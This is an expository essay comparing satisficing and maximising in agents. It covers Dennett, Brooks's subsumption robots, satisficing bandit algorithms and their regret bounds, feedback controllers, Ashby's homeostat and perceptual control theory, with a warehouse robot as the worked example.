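Sorting the world like this is hard because the robot's actions change some things and leave others alone. In a toy world of coloured blocks, a designer could write one rule that moving a block leaves red blocks red, another for blue blocks, and so on for every property. A general rule that red things stay red would be shorter, but it becomes false once the robot can paint. AI researchers call this the *frame problem*, and Dennett didn't claim to have solved it.

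### Brooks's layered robots

In the mid-1980s, a typical robot built a model of the world from its sensor readings, made a plan, and carried it out. It could not run until the parts for every step existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Further layers would build maps and make plans.

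Brooks built and debugged the lowest layer first and never altered it afterwards. A higher layer can read the lower layer's data and replace some of its signals, but the lower layer keeps running. If the higher layer is too slow to produce an answer, the robot still does something sensible, such as avoiding a chair while it deliberates.

One module, called Avoid, shows what a sufficient routine can look like. It treats each point that the sonar detects as pushing the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, so a chair leg one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. It adds these forces to a pull in the robot's intended direction, which it receives as a separate input. If the total force is large enough, the robot moves in the direction of that force. The module doesn't compare possible directions. Yet Brooks notes that the resulting direction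 is the tangent to a minimum-energy path computed in earlier work, so an observer could correctly describe the routine as minimising something.

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports that robots of this kind were soon moving quickly around the laboratory while conventional ones were still planning, but their later record was less impressive. The most capable of them, Herbert, was built to fetch drink cans from offices, and Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. Critics complained that higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a basic behaviour, or to the vehicle, could require redesigning the entire controller. They also found that the same sensor reading could call for different responses in different contexts.

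Gat helped develop a competing approach, which may bias this account, and he acknowledges that Herbert's task was unusually ambitious. His alternative still has a layer of fast routines, but a second layer chooses between them using memories of past events, and a third, slower layer makes plans. This keeps the main advantage of Brooks's design, because the robot can keep reacting while it plans.

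### When the assumptions fail

A simple routine can fail when its assumptions do not hold. For example, a smooth wall can reflect a robot's sonar away like a mirror, so the robot detects no obstacle. If it acts only on its latest readings, it may then drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier.

A permanent change in the environment can push the battery robot's charge outside its range. Suppose the crates become heavier, so that each drains 30 percentage points instead of 10. Under the engineer's switch, the robot starts at 80% and works, which takes it to 50%. Since 50% is above the switch's threshold of 40%, the robot works again and falls to 20%, well outside the range. It then charges to 80% and repeats the cycle.

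A maximiser that still calculates with the old figure does even worse than the switch. It also works at 50 per cent and falls to 20, but it then charges only to 50 before working again. Each crate now requires three steps of charging, so both robots deliver one crate every four steps. But the maximiser spends half its steps outside the range, compared with a quarter for the switch, and averages a reward of −2.25 per step, compared with −1. A maximiser with the correct figure would wait until it had 70 per cent before working, and would average 0.25.

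A fixed routine can fail when the world changes, but so can exact maximisation with a fixed model. Neither robot can detect that its assumption is out of date. An engineer could give the switch this ability by adding a rule that raises its lower threshold by 10 points each time the charge leaves the range. After one failure the threshold would be 50, and from then on the switch would keep the charge in range and also average 0.25.

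This is roughly what Dennett means by self-monitoring. He once had a dog that liked to fetch tennis balls but couldn't hold two at once. When there were two on the lawn, it would drop one to grab the other, then see the dropped ball and go back for it. After twenty or thirty swaps it stopped. The dog never unlearned the bad rule, but something in it was sensitive to excessive repetition and interrupted the cycle. Gat similarly advises engineers that, since no routine on a real robot will always work, each should at least detect its own failures so that another part of the system can respond.

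But the monitor is also a routine, and it can go wrong too. If the battery gauge read 10 points too high, a charge of 30 would show as 40, and the added rule would not detect that the robot had left its range.

### The Panglossian slide

Even if all real agents satisfice, it doesn't follow that they should. Dennett warns against the temptation to conclude that satisficing is the best structure for decisions because it is the basic one. He then describes how people tend to weaken their claims to have found the best design. A department with good reasons for every step of its procedure might announce that it has found the best of all possible designs. When challenged, it can say instead that this was the best it could come up with, given its limitations. Dennett calls this retreat the "Panglossian slide", after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believes that this is the best of all possible worlds.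 A pessimist could believe the same, since a better world may not have been possible.

The difference matters for how people treat strangers in need. Moral theories easily explain what to do when a drowning man calls for help. Dennett finds it harder to explain how anyone should deal with a thousand such calls a day, each with detailed information about how to respond. Most people ignore nearly all of them, and Dennett thinks that finite beings have to rely on some such defaults. He may be right, but people could ignore somewhat fewer calls, and needing some defaults doesn't justify the particular ones they have.

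Dennett's own standard is a manual that an ideally rational agent would write for itself, knowing all its limitations. This seems close to Lieder and Griffiths's resource rationality. A defender of maximising could accept it, because the manual would contain the best procedures available to an agent with those limits.

Dennett answers that nothing settles which limits to hold fixed. The department takes its deadline and its duty to consider everyone as given, but it could try to postpone the deadline or renegotiate the duty, and each choice would make a different procedure best. This is a good reason not to call any routine optimal without qualification, but a much weaker reason to stop comparing routines. Dennett himself ranks selecting by grades above selecting by the number of letters in an applicant's surname. To do so, he needs some idea of what a better result would be, which the sufficing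 principle doesn't provide. If the department ran the competition every year, it could check how past winners had turned out and keep whichever first cut produced the best ones. It would then be maximising over routines, even though each year's competition still ended with a lottery.

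## Learning algorithms that aim for a target level

A department that compared its first cuts from year to year would get one result a year, each partly due to luck, and would have to decide how long to keep trying methods that had done badly so far. Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options, and each option gives rewards that vary randomly around an average the agent doesn't know. Simon's house seller could compare each offer directly with an aspiration level, but an agent in a bandit problem can only compare its estimate of each option's average with that level.

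Suppose the warehouse robot can take an east route or a west route to the loading bay. It gets a reward of 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. The east route is on time for 60 per cent of trips and the west route for 40 per cent, but the robot has to find this out. If it always took the route with the better record so far, it would go west forever after one late trip east and one on-time trip west. So it also has to *explore*, which means trying options that look worse in case they are better than they look.

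The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the expected amount by which an agent falls short of one that picks the best option every time. If μ\* is the best option's average reward and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the option chosen at trial t, then:

regret = E[ Σₜ (μ\* − μ(aₜ)) ]

A robot that goes west on 20 trips out of 100 has a regret of 20 × 0.2 = 4 on-time trips. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, measure performance against a fixed level L instead:

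satisficing regret = E[ Σₜ max(L − μ(aₜ), 0) ]

With a target level of 0.5, the same 20 trips add 0.1 each to satisficing regret, or 2 in total. Taking a third route that was on time for 55 per cent of trips would add nothing to satisficing regret but 0.05 per trip to ordinary regret. A robot that settled on that route would meet its target on average but fall further behind the best possible record with each trip.

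### Policy satisficing

The simplest algorithm for this problem is close to Simon's procedure. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, call it *policy satisficing*. Michel and colleagues analyse a version that works as follows:

1. Try every option once.
2. If the observed average of at least one option meets the level, choose the option with the highest observed average.
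3. Otherwise, choose an option at random.
4. Update the averages and go back to step 2.

The robot keeps to a route only while that route's record meets the target level. If a run of late trips pulls the record below the level, and no other route's record meets it, the robot starts exploring again.

Michel and colleagues proved that if the best option is better than the level, this algorithm's satisficing regret never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs. For each option below the level, let d be how far it falls short, and let e be how far the best option exceeds the level. The limit is the sum, over all the options that fall short, of:

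d + 2/d + 2d/e²

For the two routes and a level of 0.5, d and e are both 0.1, and the limit is 40.1. With a level of 0.59, the limit is about 3,811. The east route still meets the higher level, but by so little that its record will often fall below 0.59 by chance, and the robot will start exploring again. These are upper limits that hold for a wide range of reward distributions, so the actual regret may be much lower.

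Random exploration can cause high regret when few options are good enough. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi simulated 100 options and set the target level halfway between the best and the second best. Policy satisficing's regret rose rapidly because most of the options it tried at random were far worse than the best one.

### Risk-sensitive satisficing

The algorithm that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi propose uses the level to decide which option to explore as well as when to stop. *Risk-sensitive satisficing* gives every option a score:

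score = (share of past trials) × (observed average − L)

The agent then chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose the robot has made 80 trips east, 60 per cent of them on time, and 20 trips west, 40 per cent of them on time.

| Level | East | West | Next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 | East |
| 0.7 | 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 | 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06 | West |

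With a target level of 0.5, the east route is good enough and the robot stays with it. With a level of 0.7, neither route is good enough, and the robot tries the west route again. The west route has the worse record, but its shortfall counts for less because the robot has tried it so little, which is a form of optimism about neglected options.

When several options meet the level, the formula favours those with more trials. With a level of 0.3, an option that averaged 0.4 over ten trials beats one that averaged 0.5 over four. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi interpret this as caution, since an option with few trials may only seem to meet the level. However, the agent can stay with the worse of two acceptable options.

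The agent still compares every option on every trial and picks the one with the highest score, so in that sense it is a maximiser, although its score is not an estimate of expected reward. Like Simon's chooser, it has a standard for what is good enough, but it doesn't save effort by leaving options unexamined.

### Why regret can stay finite

An agent that has to find the best option can never stop checking the others. The robot's west route was on time for 8 trips out of 20. A route with a true on-time rate of 70 per cent would do that badly in about 1 of every 200 runs of 20 trips. If the robot never went west again, it would lose 0.1 per trip forever in those cases, and its expected regret would grow in proportion to the number of trips. The robot does better if it rechecks the west route at longer and longer intervals.

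Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials for any algorithm that performs reasonably well whatever the options are like. For routes with on-time rates of 60 and 40 per cent, regret in the long run is at least 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the number of trips, so every tenfold increase in trips adds at least 5.7 to the regret.

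An agent with a target level of 0.5 can correct its mistakes more easily. If it is wrong about the route it is using, further trips on that route will reveal the mistake. Being wrong about a route it has abandoned adds no satisficing regret as long as the current route is good enough.

In risk-sensitive satisficing, multiplying every score by the total number of trials turns each one into a running total of reward minus L, without changing which is highest. With a level of 0.5, a punctual trip adds 0.5 to a route's total and a late one subtracts 0.5. On average, the east route's total rises by 0.1 per trip and the west route's falls by 0.1. A lucky start can put the west route ahead, but each further trip west tends to reduce its lead. The chance that it is still ahead shrinks exponentially with the number of trips, so the expected number of trips west is finite.

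If the level lies between the best option and the second best, only the best option is good enough, and ordinary regret stays finite too. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest reward probabilities and pᵢ the probability for option i. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derive this limit for a level halfway between p₁ and p₂:

regret ≤ Σᵢ (p₁ − pᵢ)(½ + 1/φᵢ²), where φᵢ = (p₁ − p₂)/(2σᵢ)

The sum covers every option except the best, and σᵢ is the larger of the standard deviations of the rewards from option i and from the best option. For the robot's two routes, the limit is 4.9. A maximiser without the level would eventually lose more than that with every tenfold increase in the number of trips. The limit grows as the options become harder to tell apart, and is about 500 for probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499. In 1,000 simulations of that case, the average regret stayed below the limit, and after a million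 trials the agent was choosing the better option almost every time.

The derivation requires rewards of 0 or 1, reward probabilities that never change, one option strictly better than all the others, and a target level strictly between the reward probabilities of the top two options. The level can move as long as it stays between those probabilities or settles there after a finite time. The derivation also treats the number of trials of each option as fixed, although it depends on earlier results, and assumes that nearly all trials already go to the best option. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge in a footnote that this is not mathematically strict and that the limit may be inaccurate.

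The general result does not depend on this derivation, because Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet had already proved in 2013, for other algorithms, that an agent can keep its regret finite if it knows a level that separates the best option from the rest. Their work was about ordinary maximisation, which suggests that the benefit comes from knowing the level rather than from satisficing. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call having such a level a type of "cheating", since an agent usually cannot know it.

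In the simulations with 100 options, risk-sensitive satisficing found the best option sooner than UCB1-Tuned, a standard maximising algorithm, and had lower regret. But UCB1-Tuned was not given the target level that risk-sensitive satisficing used. Another algorithm was given the gap between the best two options and still did worse than risk-sensitive satisficing.

The case for satisficing is stronger when the task sets the target level. For example, an animal might need to find food on half its foraging trips to survive, and several feeding grounds might meet that target. The animal can then keep its satisficing regret finite without knowing which ground is best.

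Similarly, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard found in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) that regret has to grow logarithmically for a maximiser but can stay bounded for an agent that accepts a small chance of being wrong about whether its option meets the level. The 2017 journal version also claimed a logarithmic minimum on regret for satisficing. Michel and colleagues showed that this claim was mistaken. Its proof required the agent to find every option that met the level, when the agent only needed one.

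### When the level may be out of reach

All these guarantees fail if no option meets the level. With a level of 0.7, policy satisficing would eventually choose between the robot's two routes at random, for an average loss of 0.1 per trip. Risk-sensitive satisficing would lose only 0.05. Every trip east would lower the east route's running total by 0.1 on average, and every trip west would lower the west route's by 0.3. The robot would keep switching to whichever total was higher, so it would make about three trips east for each trip west. Its choices get closer to random as the level rises, so with a level of 1 it would make three trips east for every two west and lose 0.08 per trip.

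Michel and colleagues designed *SAT-UCB* for agents that don't know whether their level is attainable. It borrows from UCB1, a maximising algorithm that gives each option an upper confidence bound, which is an optimistic estimate of its average reward:

upper bound = observed average + √(2 ln f(t) / n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)² grows slightly faster than the number of trials t. UCB1 always chooses the option with the highest upper bound. An option's bound rises slowly while the agent neglects it, so the agent eventually comes back to it. SAT-UCB tries every option once and then applies these rules:

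1. If any observed average meets the level, choose one of the options that meet it.
2. If none does, but some upper bounds do, choose at random among those options.
3. If no upper bound meets the level either, choose as UCB1 would.

After the robot's first 100 trips, the upper bounds are about 1.04 for the east route and 1.28 for the west. UCB1 would send the robot west next, whatever the target level. SAT-UCB would send it east under the first rule if the level is 0.5, or pick a route at random under the second rule if the level is 0.7. With a level of 0.7, if the observed averages stayed at 0.6 for east and 0.4 for west, the west route's upper bound would fall below the level after roughly 500 trips in total, and the random trips west would stop. The robot would then go east until the east route's upper bound also fell below 0.7, and after that it would behave like UCB1.

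If the best option exceeds the level, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret has the same kind of fixed limit as policy satisficing, but with 7d/e² in place of 2d/e². If the level is out of reach, its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically. The agent therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the level is within reach.

Michel and colleagues tested SAT-UCB on 20 options with average rewards from 0 to 0.95. When the target level was 0.8, which four options met, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret levelled off, while that of UCB1 and the other existing algorithms kept growing. When the target was 1, which no option could meet, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB1, mainly because it explored at random early on. SAT-UCB+, a simpler variant without the random exploration, did better than SAT-UCB in both cases, but no limit on its satisficing regret has been proven. A reviewer had found an error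 in an earlier proof for essentially the same variant.

### The level as a starting belief

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, offer another way of understanding what the level does in risk-sensitive satisficing. Adding L to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the result is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − share of trials) × L + (share of trials) × observed average

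This has the same form as a standard Bayesian estimate, which starts from the average the agent expects before it has any evidence (the prior mean) and moves towards the data as they come in. Here the level is the prior mean for every option, so the agent behaves as if each option were exactly good enough until it has used a large share of its trials to find otherwise. At a level of 0.7, the robot's estimates are 0.62 for the east route and 0.64 for the west, so it goes west, as before.

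The method only resembles Bayesian inference, because the weight of its prior depends on how often the agent has tried other options. The estimate for an abandoned option drifts back towards the level even though the agent keeps all the data. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting". They simulated two options with reward probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and a level of 0.6, and made the agent alternate between them for 100 trials before letting it choose. It then abandoned the worse option, and its estimate for that option drifted back to 0.6. The agent still didn't return to it, because its estimate for the other option was close to 0.8.

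The reinterpretation leaves the algorithm's choices unchanged, so it cannot improve performance. It does predict that changing how much food an animal needs should change how the animal values a feeding ground it has abandoned. Shinriki and colleagues have not tested this prediction.

They also propose a way to lower a level that is too high. When no option meets the level, the agent takes the option with the best observed average, g, and compares each other option j with it. It first measures how strongly the data count against j being as good as g:

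τ = exp(−nⱼ Dⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of trials of j, and Dⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two observed success rates are. A value of τ close to 1 means that the evidence against j is weak. The agent then calculates a candidate level, where m stands for an observed average:

Lⱼ = m(g) + τ/(1 − τ) × (m(g) − m(j))

It uses the highest candidate as its new level, unless that is higher than the original level. For the robot with a level of 0.7, τ is about 0.20 and the new level is about 0.65. The scores become −0.039 for the east route and −0.050 for the west, so the robot now goes east. If it had made only 10 trips west with the same on-time rate, the highest candidate would have been 0.76, so the level would have stayed at 0.7 and the robot would have gone west to learn more.

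In 1,000 simulations with eight options and a level of 1, regret grew in proportion to the number of trials when the level was fixed. Adjusting the level reduced regret to below that of SAT-UCB+. This is a modest success, because SAT-UCB+ acts as UCB1 whenever no observed average meets the level, and UCB1 is not the strongest maximising algorithm. The adjustment also has no proven limit on regret, since the new level is not guaranteed to lie between the best two options. All the simulations used rewards of 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities.

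An agent that lowers its level in this way is also less clearly a satisficer. It uses the data to decide when to abandon the original level, and then concentrates on the best option it has found, much as a maximiser would.

### Large numbers of options, and many states

If a shop with a revenue target can choose from a continuous range of prices, some prices will miss the target by a tiny amount. The limits for policy satisficing and SAT-UCB contain the term 2/d, which becomes infinite as the shortfall d approaches zero. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, avoid this with an algorithm called SELECT. It runs an ordinary maximising algorithm for a while, then randomly picks one of the options that algorithm tried. It tests this option a set number of times, then keeps choosing it until a cautious estimate of its average reward falls below the target level.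 Then it starts another round.

SELECT's satisficing regret has a fixed limit that depends on how far the best option exceeds the level, but not on how narrowly other options miss it. If no option reaches the level, SELECT keeps the guarantee of the maximising algorithm it uses. Feng and colleagues also proved that some dependence on the best option's margin is unavoidable, because for a finite set of options the worst-case regret is at least proportional to the number of options divided by that margin.

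In an expanded version of the paper, Feng and colleagues modified SELECT so that its chance of a very large regret falls off quickly while its expected satisficing regret remains finite. Earlier work had shown that this chance falls off slowly for maximising algorithms whose expected regret grows only logarithmically. Compared with the results that rely on knowing a value between the best two options, this difference is better evidence that aiming for a level is easier than maximising.

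Unlike choices in a bandit problem, the battery robot's choices affect its later situation, because working now leaves it with less charge. Treating every policy as a separate option would reduce its problem to a bandit, but 20 states with two actions in each already give more than a million policies.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, extend the approach to problems with a finite number of states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. This condition lets it recover from mistakes. The target is a level of average reward per step. Their more general algorithm, SAT-UCRL, has these guarantees:

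| Level | Satisficing regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the second-best policy's average | Finite | Can grow in proportion to time |
| Between the best and second-best averages | Finite | Finite |
| Above the best average | Grows in proportion to time | Grows as for a standard maximising algorithm |

Here, "second-best" means the highest average below the best. If the level equals the best average, there is no proof that satisficing regret stays finite. The limits also rise steeply with the number of states and the time needed to move between them, although Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think that part of this rise comes from their method of proof. These results do not cover the large neural networks used in modern reinforcement learning. Shinriki and colleagues report that their group has extended risk-sensitive satisficing to such networks, but the finite-regret result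 for risk-sensitive satisficing applies only to bandits.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's algorithms use the level to decide whether they have explored enough, but they still look for the best policy. They repeatedly build a model of the environment from their data and calculate the policy with the highest average reward in that model. If that policy meets the level, they follow it for a while; otherwise they explore further. A battery robot with a target of 0.4 crates per step would therefore deliver 0.5, the most it can, if its model was accurate. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner note that the calculation could stop as soon as it found a policy certain to meet the level in the model. The robot could then settle for a policy that was good enough, but it could also still choose the best one.

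## Feedback loops that hold a variable in range

The satisficing algorithms for bandit problems record how well each option has done and compare it with a target level. A thermostat only measures the temperature, compares it with the set point, and turns the heating on or off. It doesn't record past results or estimate future ones. Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the action counteracts the difference that triggered it.

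### Regulating the battery

Suppose the warehouse robot can now charge by any amount in a step, or use up extra charge on moving crates, and its electronics drain 5 points per step whatever it does. Its set point is 60 per cent. At each step it measures its charge x and corrects a fixed fraction k of the difference from 60, so the charge at the next step is:

x′ = x + k(60 − x) − 5

The difference 60 − x is the *error*, and k is the *gain*. With k = 0.5 and a starting charge of 80, the charge goes to 65, then 57.5, then 53.75, and settles at 50. It settles there because the error of 10 produces a correction of 5, which offsets the 5 points the electronics drain. At 60 the error is zero, so the robot makes no correction and the drain lowers the charge.

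In general, the charge settles 5/k points below the set point, so a higher gain reduces the offset. But a higher gain can also make the charge overshoot, because each step multiplies the gap between the charge and its settling level by 1 − k. For gains between 1 and 2, the charge alternates above and below that level and gets closer with each step. For gains above 2, it gets further away. With k = 3, a robot whose charge starts at 60 goes to 55, 65, 45, 85 and then 5. Since the gain must be below 2 for the charge to settle, a loop of this kind can't settle within 2.5 points of its set point.

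An *integral term* removes the offset. The robot keeps a running total of its errors and adds a fraction of that total to each correction. The total keeps growing while the charge is below 60, so the charge can only settle where the error is zero. With k = 0.5 and a tenth of the running total, the charge rises from 50 to 59 in nine steps and eventually settles at 60. The integral term also corrects for changes in the load. If the drain doubled to 10 points, the simple loop would settle at 40, the edge of the designer's range, but adding the integral term would return the charge to 60.

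Many industrial controllers also have a third term. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, gives the standard formula, in which u is the controller's output, e is the error, and a, b and c are constants:

u = a·e + b·∫e dt + c·de/dt

The last term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot. According to Moore, engineers can often set b and c to zero.

Delay makes any of these loops harder to stabilise. If the robot's gauge reading is one step old, the oscillations grow at any gain above 1, rather than above 2. A feedback loop also controls only what it measures, so if the gauge read 10 points too high, the integral term would hold the real charge at 50.

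### Ranges and anticipation

A charge of 50 misses the set point but is well within the designer's range. An animal needs to stay in its viable range, and a set point is one possible way to do that. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe homeostasis as keeping an organism within the limited set of states it normally occupies.

They base this on the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework in which organisms survive by avoiding sensory states that are improbable for their kind. Being on dry land, for example, is improbable for a fish but not for a land animal. Free energy stands in for this improbability, so an organism that stays within its usual states can be described as minimising it. Corcoran and colleagues caution that an organism described this way doesn't necessarily carry out any such calculation.

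All the loops so far act only after an error occurs. Suppose the robot's charge is at 60 per cent when it has to move a heavy load, which uses 30 points at once. The charge falls to 30, and the correction comes too late to keep it in range. If the robot could predict the load, it could raise its set point to 75 beforehand and finish at 45. Biologists call this kind of predictive regulation *allostasis*.

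*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes dogs with an opening in the gullet that kept water from reaching the stomach. After some hours without water, they drank roughly the amount that would have made up the deficit and then stopped. A loop that measured only the water in the body would have kept them drinking, because they had absorbed none. Even ordinary drinking therefore seems to involve some prediction of how the water will affect the body. A regulator that anticipates needs some of the same knowledge as a maximiser that plans ahead, though it can use that knowledge just to keep a variable in range.

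### Ashby's homeostat

The battery loop works only if someone chooses a gain with the right sign and a suitable size. Ashby built a machine, the *homeostat*, that could find workable settings for itself. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, which pushed on those units' magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either returned to the centre after a disturbance or kept swinging further away.

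A rotary switch on each of the four units changed the unit's connections. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. A switch stayed where it was while its magnet was within about 45 degrees of the centre. If the magnet swung further, the switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back within that range.

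Ashby called this arrangement of two nested loops *ultrastability*. The inner loop moves the magnets while the connections stay fixed. The outer loop changes the connections when the inner loop fails to keep the magnets within their limits.

The battery robot could find its gain in the same way. Suppose it picks a gain at random between −4 and 4, and picks again whenever its charge leaves the 40–80 range. Only gains between 0.25 and 2, about 22 per cent of the possibilities, let the charge settle within the range, so the robot would need four or five picks on average. It would then keep the first gain that worked, even if the charge settled at 41. This is satisficing applied to control rules instead of actions, and is close to the policy satisficing algorithm, which also picks at random while nothing meets its level.

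In one demonstration, Ashby twice reversed a connection in a homeostat with a single working unit, which drove the magnet away from the centre. The first time, the next switch position happened to restore stability. The second time, three positions failed before the fourth worked. He also tried complications that he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. With three units running, he joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it.

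Ashby compares the homeostat with an aircraft's autopilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round makes every roll worse and never stops doing so. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its connections until it found some that levelled the plane. Ashby concludes that such an ultrastable pilot could "safely be joined to the ailerons at random", though this would be true only if the plane could survive the failed attempts.

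### Why the search becomes hopeless

The homeostat has to find a setting that works in all its environments at once. In Ashby's illustration, a setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the machine takes one second on average to find a setting that is stable in one environment. The average search takes 100 seconds if the setting has to work in three environments, and 3.2 billion centuries if it has to work in twenty.

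When many variables depend on one another, a setting that steadies one may upset the rest. Ashby concluded that a homeostat with as many variables as a human brain would have practically no chance of finding a setting that steadied them all. If people had to wait for one setting to give them all their adult abilities at once, he wrote, "we would wait for ever".

Ashby's solution was to divide the system into parts that adapt separately. If 20 independent parts each take a second on average to find a setting that works, and each then keeps that setting, searching them one after another takes about 20 seconds. Ashby cites an experiment on a sea anemone to show that animals can learn piecemeal. An experimenter alternately offered meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice to the tentacles on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, those tentacles accepted only the meat. The tentacles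 on the other side still accepted both and had to learn the difference separately.

When parts work independently, what one learns doesn't help the others, as the anemone shows. A task can be divided among them only if it consists of independent subtasks. The four magnets of a fully connected homeostat can't be controlled separately, because moving any one of them disturbs the other three.

Ashby acknowledged other weaknesses. A homeostat that has adapted to one environment and then to another has to adapt all over again if it returns to the first. It also can't foresee sudden dangers, so it would do nothing to avoid a magnet position that released a powerful spring. Ashby replied that animals walk into traps too, and that similar failures were evidence that he had copied the brain correctly. This is a reasonable defence of the homeostat as a model of the brain, but it doesn't show that the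 machine would be useful to an engineer.

Ashby had also imagined a homeostat that could move around in search of light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes one that Battle built as a two-wheeled robot, with one unit for each motor. The robot chose new random connections if the light became too dim or a motor got stuck at its limit, and Battle counted a solution as stable if it lasted for a minute. In one solution, the robot drove backwards in circles around the lamp, taking about 6.7 seconds per lap. In many others, which Battle calls "degenerate", it spun on the spot and kept the same connections because the light stayed bright enough. Later researchers applied a similar idea inside the controller by giving individual artificial neurons a range of activity to maintain.

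### Perceptual control theory

In the 1950s, the medical physicist William Powers began to develop *perceptual control theory*, a theory of behaviour based on feedback. According to the theory, animals vary what they do to keep what they perceive close to a desired value. Mansell (2011) writes in *Control of Perception Should be Operationalized as a Fundamental Property* that a feedback loop uses behaviour to control perception and doesn't control behaviour itself. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind constantly adjusts the steering wheel, keeping the view of the lane ahead almost the same.

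Powers placed the desired values inside the animal, whereas a person sets a thermostat from outside. He arranged the animal's loops in layers, with the output of each loop serving as the set point for the one below. Only the lowest loops act directly on the body. Johnson, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of a Perceptual Controller for an Inverted Pendulum Robot*, give the example of someone drinking from a cup of cold water. The top loop compares the temperature at the lips with the temperature the person wants. Its output specifies how the angle of the wrist should change, and lower loops make that change.

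Moore notes that feedback control is used throughout robotics, but that engineers usually use a single loop and tune the controller with a model of the machine. A layered perceptual controller has no such model, though someone still has to choose what each layer perceives.

Powers also proposed that the loops change through *reorganisation*. When an internal error persists, the system alters its own gains and connections at random until the error subsides. This resembles ultrastability, but *High Performance on Atari Games Using Perceptual Control Architecture Without Training* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2022) describes reorganisation as a random walk, in which each arrangement is a modification of the last. The homeostat's successive settings are unrelated to each other. A random walk can build on a partial success if small changes usually have small effects, so it may avoid some of the homeostat's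 fruitless searching.

### Tests against optimal control and deep learning

Johnson and colleagues tested a perceptual controller on a standard engineering problem, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Their controller had four layers. The top layer compared the position of the weight at the end of the pole with its set point and output the speed at which the weight should move. The second layer turned this speed into a horizontal distance between cart and weight, the third turned that distance into a speed for the cart, and the fourth turned that speed into a force.

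The main alternative was a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard method of optimal control. It chooses forces that minimise a total cost over time:

J = ∫ (weighted squared errors + weighted squared force) dt

In a simulation, Johnson and colleagues pushed the cart with a force of 5 newtons for 1.5 seconds. The system took nearly 6 seconds to recover under LQR, while the cart hardly moved under the perceptual controller. They then tested the controllers on a two-wheeled Lego robot, which has the same balancing problem. The perceptual controller kept it within about 2 degrees of upright and 5 millimetres of its target position. LQR and a simpler controller both let it rock by about 5 degrees.

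LQR is optimal only for a simplified mathematical model of the robot and for the weights the engineer has chosen. The real robot had friction and sensor noise that the model left out, so the result shows that a controller can be optimal for the model and still do worse than a satisfactory one on a real robot. It doesn't show that a satisfactory controller can beat a true optimum.

It is unclear how much of the difference came from perceptual control itself. Johnson and colleagues tuned all the controllers by hand, and mention another laboratory's LQR that kept a similar robot within about 3 degrees. Their perceptual controller also included a leaky integrator, a running total of errors in which older errors gradually count for less. The LQR had no equivalent and drifted away from its target position. An LQR with an integral term would have been a fairer comparison. On the physical robot,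 they formally tested recovery from pushes only with the perceptual controller, because they couldn't reliably repeat the same push.

Gulrez and Mansell compared perceptual control with deep reinforcement learning on three Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Their agent's top loop tried to hold the horizontal distance between the ball and the paddle at zero, and three lower loops converted this into button presses. All the gains were 1, and the agent had no training. These are some of the best scores they list:

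| Player | Training frames (millions) | Breakout | Pong | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual control agent | 0 | 862 | 21 | 203,261 |
| DQN | 10 | 418.5 | 21 | 42,684 |
| A3C | 100 | 551.6 | 11.4 | 331,628 |
| Rainbow | 200 | 120 | 21 | 506,817 |
| IQN | 200 | 734 | 21 | 698,045 |
| Human record | – | 864 | 21 | 91,862,206 |
| Random play | – | 2 | −20 | 16,257 |

The perceptual control agent beat four deep reinforcement learning programs (DQN, A3C, Rainbow and IQN) at Breakout and came within two points of the human record, but three of the four did better at Video Pinball. Its Pong score of 21 may overstate how well it usually played. Random play scores −20, so the scores are presumably winning margins, and 21 would mean that the opponent never scored. Elsewhere in the paper, Gulrez and Mansell mention winning by 5 or 6 points, which suggests that 21 was far from typical.

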